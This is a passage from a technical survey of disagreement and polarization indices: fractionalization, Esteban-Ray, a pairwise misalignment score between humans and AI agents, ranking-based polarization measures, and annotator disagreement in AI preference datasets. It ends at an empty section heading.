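Tastle and Tastle also propose a "strength of consensus" for student teams that rate their own work. It measures how close the ratings are to a fixed target, "strongly agree", instead of how far they are from the mean, so it doesn't show how divided a team is. A team whose members all strongly disagree would score 0, although they agree with one another completely.

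### Fractionalization and the Reynal-Querol index

Two randomly drawn people both belong to group i with probability pᵢ². Fractionalization, the chance that they belong to different groups, is therefore

Fractionalization = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Two equal camps score 0.5 and ten equal camps score 0.9. Economists have long used this index to measure ethnic diversity, including in studies of civil war. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2005), in *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars*, argue that it is the wrong index for that purpose, because the danger is greatest when a large minority faces a majority. They use an index that Reynal-Querol had proposed earlier:

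Reynal-Querol = 4 Σ pᵢ² (1 − pᵢ)

This is the Esteban-Ray index with α = 1 and a distance of 1 between any two groups. The factor of 4 makes the maximum 1, which the index reaches only when there are two groups of equal size.

| Number of equal camps | Entropy (bits) | Fractionalization | Reynal-Querol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
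| 10 | 3.32 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

The fractionalization and Reynal-Querol indices differ in how much each group contributes to the score. Suppose three groups hold 70, 20 and 10 percent of the population. The largest group accounts for 46 percent of the fractionalization score and the smallest for 20 percent. For the Reynal-Querol score, those shares are 78 and 5 percent.

With only two groups, the Reynal-Querol index is always twice the fractionalization index, so both rank two-way choices between AI answers in the same order. The rankings can differ when annotators have more options. If annotators divide evenly among four answers instead of two, fractionalization rises from 0.50 to 0.75, while the Reynal-Querol index falls from 1 to 0.75.

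Montalvo and Reynal-Querol found that their polarization index helps explain where civil wars occur, while many earlier studies had found no such relationship for fractionalization. In *Ethnicity and Conflict*, Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2012) argue that both indices matter, depending on what the groups are fighting over. Polarization drives conflict when the prize is political power or religious dominance, which every member of the winning group enjoys in full. If the winners must divide the prize, as with oil revenue, fractionalization matters more. Their theory also includes a third index, the Greenberg-Gini, which is the Esteban-Ray index with α = 0 and so gives large groups no extra weight.

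In data on 138 countries from 1960 to 2008, higher polarization and higher fractionalization were both associated with more conflict. A higher Greenberg-Gini index was associated with less conflict after controlling for the other two. Ethnic wars are very different from disputes about AI systems, but the result is a reason not to assume that the average conflict between pairs, which is what the misalignment score measures, predicts how much fighting there will be.

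### From controversy to misalignment

The score began as a way to measure controversy. Jang, Dori-Hacohen and Allan (2017), in *Modeling Controversy within Populations*, objected that computer scientists treated controversy as a fixed property of a topic, when a topic can divide one population and not another. They defined "contention" as the probability that two randomly drawn people hold conflicting stances. If nᵢ people hold stance i, n is the size of the whole population, and every stance conflicts with every other,

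Contention = Σᵢ﹤ⱼ 2 nᵢ nⱼ / n²

People without a stance count toward n but conflict with nobody. If everyone has a stance, contention equals fractionalization. With k stances, its maximum is (k − 1)/k, reached when the groups are equal in size. Jang and colleagues divide by this value so that the maximum is always 1.

In the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, 51.9 percent of voters chose to leave, which gives a contention of 1.00 after rounding. In Gibraltar, 95.9 percent voted to remain. The chance that two randomly drawn voters there disagree is 2 × 0.959 × 0.041 = 0.079, and dividing by the maximum of 0.5 gives a contention of 0.16. *Is Climate Change Controversial?* (Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan, 2017) compared surveys of 2,002 American adults and about 3,700 members of a scientific association, and found that climate change was contentious among the public but not among the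 scientists.

Contention does not measure how much a dispute matters. A poll about "The Dress", a photograph in which people saw different colors, had a contention of 0.88, close to that of the referendum. Jang and colleagues therefore multiply contention by importance, the share of the population that the topic affects. They tested both scores on Wikipedia by checking how often each ranked a controversial article above an uncontroversial one. Contention alone did so 64.9 percent of the time and the combined score 66.0 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Importance added little in this test, though it may be necessary in theory.

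In a 2023 workshop paper, Kierans, Hazan and Dori-Hacohen turned contention into a measure of misalignment. They replaced people with agents, who can be humans or AI systems, stances with goals, and topics with "problem areas" such as grocery shopping. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, presented a fuller version at AAAI, a major AI conference. Two inputs describe each pair of agents. The conflict between their goals, c, runs from 0 for compatible goals to 1 for mutually exclusive ones. Each agent also has a weight, w, from 0 to 1, for how much it cares about the area. The score for one area is

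Misalignment = Σᵢ≠ⱼ c(gᵢ, gⱼ) √(wᵢ wⱼ) / (n(n − 1))

where gᵢ is agent i's goal and the sum covers every ordered pair of different agents. The overall score is the plain average across areas.

This is a weighted form of fractionalization. If every agent has a goal, all weights are 1 and all different goals exclude each other, the formula becomes

Misalignment = n/(n − 1) × (1 − Σ pᵢ²)

The formula includes the factor n/(n − 1) because it never pairs an agent with itself. This factor is close to 1 in a large population. Pairs in partial conflict contribute less than pairs in full conflict. Because √(wᵢ wⱼ) equals √wᵢ × √wⱼ, an agent with weight w counts as √w of an agent, so one with a weight of 0.25 counts as half. The formula has the same form as the Greenberg-Gini index, with c in place of distance, so ten equal factions that all oppose one another are more misaligned (0.9) than two equal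 camps (0.5).

The score in Kierans and colleagues' formula approaches (k − 1)/k from above, although they describe this value as an upper limit that the score never reaches. Two agents with opposite goals score 1, four agents in two opposed pairs score 0.67, and 1,000 agents in two equal camps score 0.5005. The difference disappears in large populations but matters when there are only two or three agents.

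Unlike Jang and colleagues, they do not divide the score by its maximum, which makes areas with different numbers of goals hard to compare. With two goals, a score of 0.5 means that a large population is as divided as possible. With ten goals, the same score arises when 70 percent of agents share one goal and the rest divide evenly among the other nine.

### Five simulations and two cases

Kierans and colleagues explored the score with artificial populations, changing one or two inputs at a time.

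1. Agents received one of three opposed goals at random in each of one to five problem areas. The score varied widely in small populations and settled near 0.67 in large ones, however many areas there were.
2. The number of goals per area rose from two to five. The score rose with it, toward 0.5, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.8.
3. The agents with one particular goal gradually cared less about it in one area. With two goals, the misalignment in that area fell to zero.
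4. One goal's share of 1,000 agents went from nothing to everyone. The score peaked when all goals were equally common.
5. The level of conflict varied between areas. Worlds with the same average conflict had similar scores, whether that average came from one area or three.

All of these results follow from the formula. They help show that the code works and that the score moves in sensible directions, but they are not evidence about real populations. For example, Kierans and colleagues suggest that misalignment becomes more predictable as the number of agents grows. That is true here because each agent received its goals independently. If agents copied one another's goals, they could all shift together, and a larger population would be no more predictable. The third result also depends on having only two goals. With four equally common goals, removing one group's concern still leaves three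 groups in conflict, and the area's score falls only from 0.75 to about 0.38.

The first applied case has three agents: a customer, a retailer, and the AI system that recommends the retailer's products. In food shopping, the customer wants convenience at a low price, the retailer wants profit, and the recommender's goal is to maximize order value. In household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse purchases, the retailer wants to clear its stock, and the recommender's goal stays the same.

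| Pair | Food: conflict × weight | Household goods: conflict × weight |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.1 × √(0.8 × 0.9) = 0.085 | 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.324 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.1 × √(0.8 × 1.0) = 0.089 | 0.9 × √(0.6 × 1.0) = 0.697 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.1 × √(0.9 × 1.0) = 0.095 | 0.3 × √(0.7 × 1.0) = 0.251 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.42 |

The overall score is the average of the two areas, 0.26. Kierans and colleagues note that the results match the intuition that the three agents are better aligned on groceries. But they chose the weights and conflict values themselves, so the match is not an independent test. The pairs are more informative than the average. More than half of the misalignment in household goods is between the customer and the recommender, and the retailer is also somewhat misaligned with its own recommender.

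The second case comes from CARLA, a driving simulator. A pedestrian unexpectedly appears in front of an autonomous vehicle, which must make an emergency maneuver. The case has eight problem areas, one for each kind of event that CARLA penalizes, from hitting a pedestrian to blocking a route. The vehicle and the pedestrian share the goal of avoiding every event, but Kierans and colleagues assume that they may conflict over how to avoid it. They derived the vehicle's weights from CARLA's penalties and estimated the pedestrian's weights. They then simulated 1,000 agents, varying the proportions of vehicles and pedestrians. The score was highest when the two groups were equal in size, but it stayed low at almost every proportion, even with the conflict set to its maximum.

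### How an average hides a serious conflict

Kierans and colleagues attribute the low scores in the driving case to the many areas with low weights. Avoiding a collision with a pedestrian has a weight of 0.50 for the vehicle and 0.99 for the pedestrian. With equal numbers of vehicles and pedestrians in full conflict, this area alone scores 0.35. Keeping an appropriate speed, weighted 0.30 for the vehicle and 0.01 for the pedestrian, scores 0.03. The average over all eight areas is 0.11, less than a third of the collision-avoidance score.

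Adding eight more areas that nobody cares about would halve the overall score to 0.05, even though the conflict on the road would be the same. Kierans and colleagues let each agent's weights add up to more than 1 because, when they forced the weights to a fixed total, the scores depended too much on the number of areas. Their average still has this problem when the added areas have low weights. Dividing by the total weight of the areas instead of their number would be one remedy. The driving case would then score 0.50, and areas with no weight would have no effect. A simpler remedy is to report every area separately, or at least to report the highest score next to the average.

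The weights also cause a problem when only one agent cares about an area. Suppose the vehicle's weight for hitting pedestrians is 0 instead of 0.50. The square root of 0 × 0.99 is 0, so the vehicle and pedestrian count as perfectly aligned on collisions, and the overall score falls from 0.11 to 0.06. Kierans and colleagues chose this kind of average partly so that an area would count for less when one agent cares little about it. That may be reasonable for two people who disagree about a film, but an AI system that is indifferent to someone's safety is a standard example of misalignment. An analyst could avoid the problem by recording the vehicle's goal as "keep moving", with a high weight, since this conflicts with the pedestrian's goal. But then the same behavior can get a high or low score depending on how the analyst describes it.

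### What counts as one agent

The score depends heavily on how many members each side has. If one AI system opposes 999 people who agree with one another, 999 of the 499,500 possible pairs are in conflict, and the score is 0.002. The score is low because nearly all pairs consist of two people, even though every person is in conflict with the system. With 500 people and 500 copies of the system, the score is 0.50, and with one person and 999 copies, it is 0.002 again.

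Copying an agent can also make misalignment appear to fall. In the shopping case, Kierans and colleagues note that it is easy to add agents to any category. If the retailer runs ten identical copies of the recommender instead of one, the customer gets the same recommendations as before, but the score for household goods drops from 0.42 to 0.15 because the copies all agree.

Several recent works discuss what a single AI agent is, mostly for legal or technical purposes. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an AI assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to improve a home's internet connection. The eighteen assistants could count as one agent, because they began as identical copies, or as eighteen, because each has its own task and memory. Arbel and colleagues want the law to identify units with stable, coherent goals, which would make the number of running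 copies irrelevant. They propose that this unit be a company that AIs run and humans own.

*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) distinguishes agents by what they value, how they make decisions, and what they can perceive and work out. Copies that match in all these respects would presumably count as one agent. By contrast, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) supports counting instances separately for some purposes, because instances of one model can have different users and behave differently. Each instance also has its own tools, memory and history of interactions.

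Another option is to count deployments, where a deployment is a model together with its tools, permissions, operating environment and accountable owner. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses this unit because the same product poses a different risk in a test environment than it does with access to live systems. Deployments can also be hard to count. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), an agent that delegates work to three specialist sub-agents could be one AI system or four, depending on whether the sub-agents are also on the market independently.

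The choice of how to count an AI model can change the score by a factor of more than a hundred. Suppose 500 people agree with one another, and one AI model disagrees with all of them. The model runs as 500 copies in five deployments, and 200 of the people use it.

| What counts as an AI member | AI members | Misalignment score |
|---|---|---|
| Each running copy | 500 | 0.50 |
| One for each affected user | 200 | 0.41 |
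| Each deployment | 5 | 0.02 |
| The model | 1 | 0.004 |

Running copies are usually the weakest unit to count, because a company can start or stop them at will and they may all be working toward one goal. Counting them makes sense when each copy has its own goal, as with personal assistants that pursue whatever their users want. Deployments are a better unit for a regulator who wants to know how many accountable systems conflict with the public, and affected users are better for measuring how many people are exposed to a conflict.

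Social choice theory, the study of how to combine preferences, has a rule for copies called "independence of clones". As *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) explains, the rule requires that adding near-identical candidates to an election does not change which of the other candidates can win. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) argues that the rule matters for AI because it is easy to copy a model's responses, or a whole model, and make small changes. In both papers the copies are options that people choose among, but in a mixed population they are more like additional voters, and the rule does not specify how many votes they should have.

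Counting only pairs of one human and one AI would solve part of the problem. The score would be 1 for both the single system among 999 people and the 500 copies. Copies would still matter if there were several different AI systems, because the system with the most copies would dominate the average.

The score also depends on whom the analyst includes in the population. Two opposed groups of 50 score 0.51 by themselves, but adding 900 bystanders who have no goal in that area lowers the score to 0.005.

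### Limits and uses of the score

In the appendices to a preprint of the paper, Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) list the model's limitations. It does not include hierarchy or power, so an AI system that controls a power grid counts as much as one that recommends films. It treats conflict as always symmetric. The score describes a single moment, although researchers can calculate it repeatedly to follow changes. It does not measure cooperation, so two agents who help each other score the same as two who merely do not interfere with each other.

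In the model, each agent can have only one goal per problem area. Kierans and colleagues give the example of a person who wants a cookie but also wants to eat less sugar, and they suggest splitting the area in two. They haven't tested whether this is always possible, and every split adds another area to the average. The model also assumes that agents without a goal never conflict with anyone, which is wrong when one agent wants to persuade the undecided. Other open questions are how to learn agents' goals and how to define problem areas precisely.

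The model also gives every agent the same chance of being drawn. An analyst could give some agents a higher chance, but Kierans and colleagues advise against this because they want the score to help align AI fairly. But if every copy of a system counts as a member, running 500 copies has much the same effect as giving the system 500 times the weight of a person, which brings back the unequal treatment they wanted to avoid.

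The strongest argument for the score is that it requires researchers to specify who is misaligned with whom, and on what. The 2023 workshop paper uses Facebook's recommendation system to show the differences that the label "misaligned" alone would hide. Some Americans on the right consider it misaligned because they believe it suppresses free speech, and some on the left because it spreads disinformation. Foreign propagandists whose posts it promotes may consider it well aligned with them.

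The score also shows that aligning each AI with its own user doesn't remove conflict. If 500 people are evenly divided between two opposed goals, their score is 0.50. Giving each person an assistant that shares their goal doubles both camps, so the score stays at 0.50. A measure that compared each assistant only with its user would show perfect alignment.

Kierans and colleagues suggest that policymakers could require new AI models to reach set alignment scores in chosen problem areas. If such a rule used the overall average, a developer could meet it by adding trivial areas or agents that agree with one another. To prevent this, the rule would have to fix the population, the unit of counting and the list of areas in advance. It could also set a limit for each pair of groups in each area. Checking that limit in the shopping case would show the score of 0.70 between the customer and the recommender,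 which can't be seen from the overall score of 0.26.

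## Formal results for two-way choices and rankings

When annotators choose between two answers, A and B, the votes on an item can be summarized by a single number, p, the share of annotators who chose A. An index calculated from p can show how evenly the votes split, but not whether an even split came from two camps or from people who had no preference.

### Six indices on two options

Sarle's uncorrected coefficient, (γ² + 1) / κ, is 1 for any ratings that use exactly two points of a scale, and so for every two-way vote that is not unanimous. To derive this from the skewness, γ, and the kurtosis, κ, code A as 1 and B as 0, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. The result, z, has a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and only two possible values, u and v. Therefore (z − u)(z − v) = 0, or

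z² = (u + v)z − uv

Averaging both sides over all annotators gives 1 = −uv. Multiplying both sides by z and then averaging gives u + v as the average of z³, which is the skewness. So z² = γz + 1, and squaring and averaging once more gives

κ = γ² + 1

The nDFU, by contrast, is always 0 for a two-way choice. It is above 0 only if the bars get taller at some point moving away from the tallest one, and with two bars, the only other bar can't be taller.

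The other indices depend only on p. Variance is p(1 − p) and fractionalization is 2p(1 − p). The Esteban-Ray index is p(1 − p)(pᵅ + (1 − p)ᵅ), which equals the variance when α = 1. These three indices and entropy all rise steadily as the vote approaches 50:50, and the Esteban-Ray index does so for every value of α that Esteban and Ray allow.

| Vote of ten annotators | Sarle, uncorrected | nDFU | Variance | Fractionalization | Entropy (bits) | Esteban-Ray, α = 1 |
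|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 6 to 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 8 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| 9 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

These four indices all rank items in the same order from least to most divided, but the choice of index can change which of two datasets has the higher average. If half the items in a dataset split 50:50 and the rest are unanimous, the average fractionalization is 0.25 and the average entropy is 0.50. If every item has 12 percent dissent, average fractionalization is lower, at 0.21, but average entropy is higher, at 0.53.

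### Conflict and indifference at 50:50

Suppose 100 annotators split evenly between two answers. Fifty may firmly prefer A and the other fifty B, or all 100 may prefer A on some days and B on others. It is also possible that none of them has a preference and they pick at random because the interface requires an answer.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove exactly how much a vote leaves open. They describe each item by three quantities:

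- μ, the share of votes for A minus the share for B;
- τ, persistent disagreement, which is the variance of the annotators' average answers when a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as −1;
- η, the share of judgments in which the annotator has no preference, or would decline to answer.

The vote reveals μ and nothing else. Any values of η and τ are possible as long as

η ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − η − μ²

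At 50:50, μ is 0, so both can lie anywhere from 0 to 1 if their sum is no more than 1. A clear majority doesn't determine them either. A 70:30 vote can come from 70 firm supporters of A and 30 of B, which gives τ = 0.84. It can also come from 40 supporters of A and 60 people who toss a coin, so that nobody prefers B. The proof assumes that indifferent people choose each answer equally often. If they tend to pick the answer on the left, for example, even μ becomes unreliable.

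### Data that can separate the cases

Two additions to the data distinguish the three populations, but only in combination.

| Population behind a 50:50 vote | Two annotators disagree | One annotator changes answer when asked again | Annotators choose "no preference" if they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Wavering preferences | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| No preferences | 50% | 50% | 100% |

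Repeated judgments identify τ, because the rate at which two different annotators disagree, minus the rate at which one annotator disagrees with their own earlier answer, is always τ/2. A "no preference" option identifies η. Saravanan and colleagues tested this on simulated items with identical votes but different causes. Given only 512 ordinary votes per item, a classifier did little better than chance. With repeats added, it could separate the camps but confused wavering with indifference. With the extra option instead, it confused wavering with camps. With both, it identified all three. The simulated data follow the model's assumptions, so the test confirms the algebra but doesn't show how real annotators behave.

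One of these assumptions is that an annotator's first and second answers are related only through a lasting preference. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which would make indifference look like conviction. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. If the items were evenly split and everyone took a side, τ would be 0.36, on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 1 (fixed opposing preferences). With so few comparisons, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.57. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) treats low consistency over time as a sign that annotators have no real preference, and recommends excluding such answers or giving them less weight.

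Datasets rarely let people say they are indifferent, according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025). In the aesthetic comparisons in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which allowed ties, some annotators never declared one and others did so in up to 25.7 percent of cases. The difference may partly reflect response style, a habit of using a scale in a certain way whatever the question, so a tie is imperfect evidence of indifference.

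Recording the strength of each preference is a cheaper alternative. It puts the answers on a scale, so the indices for rating scales apply again. An item looks more divided when half the annotators call A "much better" and half call B "much better" than when everyone chooses "slightly better" in one direction or the other. But people with mild, stable preferences can give the same answers as indifferent people who avoid the extremes. Response style interferes here as well. When the annotators in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* scored single items from 1 to 5, the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10 to 81 percent.

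Another source of information is how the same people answer across many items. Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections*, study votes in which each person says yes or no to many candidates. The same mathematics applies if each item is a pair of answers and "yes" means that A is better. One of their indices counts, for every two voters, the items on which they differ, and measures how much these counts vary:

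Pairwise polarization = 2 × standard deviation of the counts / number of items

With two equal and opposed camps, any two voters differ on everything or on nothing, and the index is 1. If every voter decides each item by coin toss, any two voters differ on about half the items, so the number of differences varies little from pair to pair. With 60 voters and 60 items, the index for coin-tossing is 0.18, and two other polarization indices in the paper are 0.05 and 0.07. All three are 1 for the camps, even though nearly every item splits the voters close to 50:50 in both cases.

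The contrast depends on having many items, because in a large group of coin-tossers the index is about 1/√m for m items, which is 0.13 for 60 items but 0.45 for five. Noise also hides real camps. When each vote in the two-camp example had a 60 percent chance of being replaced by a coin toss, the three indices fell to between 0.17 and 0.25. Firm preferences that are unrelated from one item to the next produce the same patterns across items as coin-tossing, so only repeated judgments can distinguish the two.

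### Agreement, diversity and polarization in rankings

Rankings contain more information than separate two-way choices, but an index can discard the extra information. Suppose six annotators rank three answers. In one group, three people choose A-B-C and three choose C-B-A. In another, each of the six possible rankings appears once. Every pair of answers splits three to three in both groups, so the data would look the same if each person had supplied only one comparison. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of training methods, reports a general result of this kind, that two-way choices cannot identify hidden types of annotators and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses.

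Can, Ozkes and Storcken (2017), in *Generalized Measures of Polarization in Preferences*, measure polarization by how evenly people divide on each pair of answers, optionally giving some pairs more weight. They point out that any measure based only on these pairwise counts gives these two groups the same score. Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections*, argue that such measures capture disagreement, which can be either polarization or diversity, and propose a separate index for each.

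Their agreement index takes, for each pair of answers, the gap between the shares of people on the two sides, and averages the gaps over all pairs. The other indices start from the distance between two rankings, meaning the number of pairs they put in opposite order. Let κ₁ be the smallest possible total distance between the annotators' rankings and one compromise ranking. For κ₂ there are two compromise rankings, and each annotator counts only the distance to the nearer one. κ₃ allows three, and so on. With n annotators and m answers,

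Polarization = 2(κ₁ − κ₂) / (n × m(m − 1)/2)

Diversity = (κ₁ + κ₂/2 + κ₃/3 + … + κₙ/n) / (n × m(m − 1)/2)

A second compromise ranking removes all the remaining distance if there are two united camps. It helps less if opinions are diverse, and a third and fourth ranking are then still useful.

For the six annotators, the denominator is 6 × 3 = 18. In the group with two camps, any compromise is a total of nine swaps from the annotators' rankings, so κ₁ = 9. Two compromises can match every ranking exactly, so κ₂ and all later terms are 0. Polarization is 2 × 9 / 18 = 1 and diversity is 9 / 18 = 0.5. In the group with all six rankings, κ₁ is again 9. The best two compromises are opposites, such as A-B-C and C-B-A, and each of the other four rankings is one swap from the nearer one, so κ₂ = 4. The later terms are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

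| Rankings of six annotators | Agreement | Polarization | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All A-B-C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three A-B-C, three A-C-B | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Three A-B-C, three C-B-A | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Each possible ranking once | 0 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

The last row has no camps, yet its polarization is above one half because three answers can be ranked in only six ways, and two compromise rankings come close to all of them. For a group with every possible ranking, Faliszewski and colleagues report a polarization of 0.23 with eight candidates, 0.13 with 20 and 0.02 with 500. Preference datasets usually compare two to four answers, and with so few the index is least able to distinguish camps from variety. With two answers, the index is twice the minority's share and again gives indifference and conflict the same value.

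Having few annotators causes a similar problem. With two annotators, κ₂ is always 0 and the polarization index is the share of pairs on which they disagree, so two people who rank at random score 0.5 on average.

Faliszewski and colleagues tested the indices on 292 artificial elections with eight candidates and 96 voters. Each index correlated strongly with closeness to the extreme case it should detect: unanimity, two opposed camps, or an even spread over all rankings. Finding the best compromise rankings is computationally hard in general, so the tests relied on approximations. Four answers have only 24 possible rankings, so approximation is unnecessary. Comparing scores across datasets is harder, at least for diversity. *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (2025) notes that the diversity index has no obvious weights or scaling, and that earlier papers made different choices.

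### Which answer divides people

A developer may want to know which answer divides annotators, as well as how divided the annotators are overall. *Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation* (Colley, Grandi and colleagues, 2023) extends a measure by Navarrete and colleagues that needs only the annotators' rankings.

To find the divisiveness of answer A, take another answer, B, and separate the people who rank A above B from those who rank B above A. In each group, calculate A's Borda score, the average share of the other answers that people rank below A. The difference between the two scores shows how far the groups disagree about A. Repeat this for every other answer and average the results:

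Divisiveness of A = average over B of (4s(1 − s))ᵅ × |difference in A's Borda score|

Here s is the share of people who prefer A to B. The exponent α controls how much the groups' sizes matter. At α = 1, the measure resembles an Esteban-Ray index of the positions that people give A, and evenly split groups count most. At α = 0, group size has no effect, so a tiny minority can make an answer highly divisive.

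Colley and colleagues give an example with ten people and six options. Nine people rank B first and C last, and one does the opposite. Five people rank A second, and five rank it fifth. At α = 0, B and C have the maximum divisiveness of 1 because of the single dissenter, and A has 0.49. At α = 1, B and C fall to 0.36, and A is one of the two most divisive options at 0.41. The order changes at an α of about 0.86. A researcher looking for neglected minorities could reasonably set α to 0, but then one careless annotator would have the same effect as a real minority.

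With two answers, the difference in Borda scores is always 1, so the measure reduces to (4p(1 − p))ᵅ. At α = 0, it equals 1 for every vote that is not unanimous, as does Sarle's coefficient.

With more than two answers, the measure does distinguish opposing camps from varied opinions. If half the people rank three answers A-B-C and half rank them C-B-A, the divisiveness of A and C is 1 and that of B is 0. If every ranking is equally common, all three answers score 0.67, because people who prefer A to B give A an average Borda score of 0.83 and the others give it 0.17, and the same gap holds for every other pair. Colley and colleagues give this baseline as 1/(m − 1) for m answers, or 0.5 for three, but their formula for divisiveness gives (m + 1)/(3(m − 1)). The baseline is 0.56 for four answers and never falls below one third, so a moderate score is not evidence of a real division.

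The measure is sensitive to missing data. Colley and colleagues simulated groups of 100 people with moderately similar rankings, deleted some of their pairwise comparisons at random, and checked whether the options stayed in the same order of divisiveness. With more than about ten options, losing 10 to 20 percent of the comparisons lowered the correlation with the original order to below 0.5.

It can also be manipulated. One person in a group of four can change which option is most divisive by submitting a false ranking. An outsider can do it by adding fake participants who copy the group's overall ranking but alternate between putting the target option first and last. In simulations with 100 random rankings of eight options, about 35 fake participants turned the least divisive option into the most divisive one. Groups with more similar opinions were harder to manipulate. These tests all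 used α = 0.

### Why no measure of divisiveness satisfies every requirement

Endriss (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Measuring Divisiveness of Proposals under Ranked Preferences*, asks what conditions any method for identifying the most divisive options should satisfy. The variance of an option's positions, an obvious candidate, fails a mild test. Adding one copy of every possible ranking shouldn't change which options are most divisive, because it treats all options alike. Suppose one person chooses A-B-C-D-E and another chooses B-A-D-C-E. Both put E last, so its variance is 0. After adding all 120 possible rankings, E has the highest variance, because it is the only option both people placed as far from the middle as possible.

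Endriss then proves three impossibility results for three or more options. All three involve the requirement that an option everyone ranks in the same position should not be among the most divisive, unless all the rankings are identical.

1. This requirement conflicts with excluding every option that everyone ranks below some other option. If half the people choose A-B-C and half choose A-C-B, only A survives the exclusion, but everyone agrees on its position.
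2. No method can meet it by moving each option to the top of everyone's ranking and checking how much polarization remains, if the polarization index treats all options alike. With A-B-C and C-B-A, moving any of the three to the top leaves two camps that disagree about the other two. B therefore counts as no less divisive than A and C.
3. It conflicts with treating similar options similarly, if the method also treats all people and all options equally. With A-B-C and C-B-A again, A and C must be most divisive and B must not be. But B is next to A in both rankings, which makes them "clones" in Endriss's sense. If A and an option that is not its clone, here C, are both most divisive, B must be too.

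The third result depends on a debatable idea of similarity. In a ranking of three options, the middle one is next to both of the others, even when those are complete opposites. Endriss accepts that the definition may be too narrow and says the results do not mean that every attempt to measure divisiveness will fail. The first conflict matters only to someone who wants options that are both divisive and popular. For most uses, it seems reasonable to give up the rule about clones and keep the requirement about fixed positions, which the Borda version of Colley and colleagues' measure largely meets. There seems to be no published reply to Endriss.

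### What preference datasets would need

Most of these measures require several judgments of the same item and several judgments from the same person, linked by an identifier. *Whose Gold?* (2026) gives examples of datasets that lack one or the other. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same item. The version of HelpSteer2 examined in the paper has no annotator identities. MultiPref has four judgments on a five-point scale for each of its 10,461 pairs. This allows some comparison between annotators, but four is far fewer than the hundreds of votes per item in Saravanan and colleagues' simulations.

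Complete rankings are scarce too. The single favorites in Community Alignment reveal the order of only three of the six pairs among four answers.

Without repeated judgments, votes may not even show which answer people like more on average. Suppose six in ten annotators prefer A by two points of reward and the other four prefer B by five. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A wins 53 percent of comparisons, although B's average reward is 0.8 points higher. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average reward without information about the annotators. The proof adds a large number of indifferent people, which moves every vote closer to 50:50 without changing which answer has the higher average.

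Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many times each person must compare the same two models on the same task to solve this problem. If a researcher estimates each person's preference and averages the estimates, a gap one tenth as large can require 100 times as many repeats. Better methods need only a fixed number of extra repeats each time the gap shrinks by a factor of ten, and no method can improve on this in the worst case. One comparison per person is not enough, however many people take part. In the January 2024 data from Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each.

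Because collecting repeated judgments for every item would be expensive, Saravanan and colleagues propose collecting them for a smaller subset and using ordinary two-way votes for the rest. This would show how much of the disagreement on the subset is persistent, but applying the result to the other items requires assuming that they are similar.

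## Annotation studies: how people disagree about AI outputs and online comments

Few published datasets include repeated judgments or a "no preference" option, so researchers look for other clues to why people split. One clue is who disagrees. If the people on each side tend to share a religion or an ethnicity, the split probably isn't noise. Another is the content of the items that divide people.

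### Why measure shape instead of agreement

Researchers usually describe disagreement among annotators with an agreement statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) argue in *Quantifying and Attributing Polarization to Annotator Groups* that such statistics can miss the cases that matter most in detecting toxic comments and hate speech. A racist comment in coded language may look harmless to most annotators but offensive to the few who belong to the targeted group, and a majority vote then discards the minority's view.

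For numerical ratings, alpha is based on the squared differences between annotators' ratings, so it measures dispersion. Suppose five annotators rate a comment 2 and five rate it 4, while a second comment gets one 1, one 2, six 3s, one 4 and one 5. Both comments have a variance of 1, so they add the same amount of disagreement to alpha. The nDFU, which detects a second peak in the histogram, is 1 for the first comment and 0 for the second.

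Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos add that most agreement statistics don't suit tasks where annotators may choose several labels for one item, and can't compare groups of annotators without modification. Fleiss's kappa also requires the same number of ratings for every item, although alpha does not. These are reasons to use a measure of shape alongside alpha, since a developer who wants to know whether new annotators would produce the same labels still needs an agreement statistic.

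### Attributing polarization to groups

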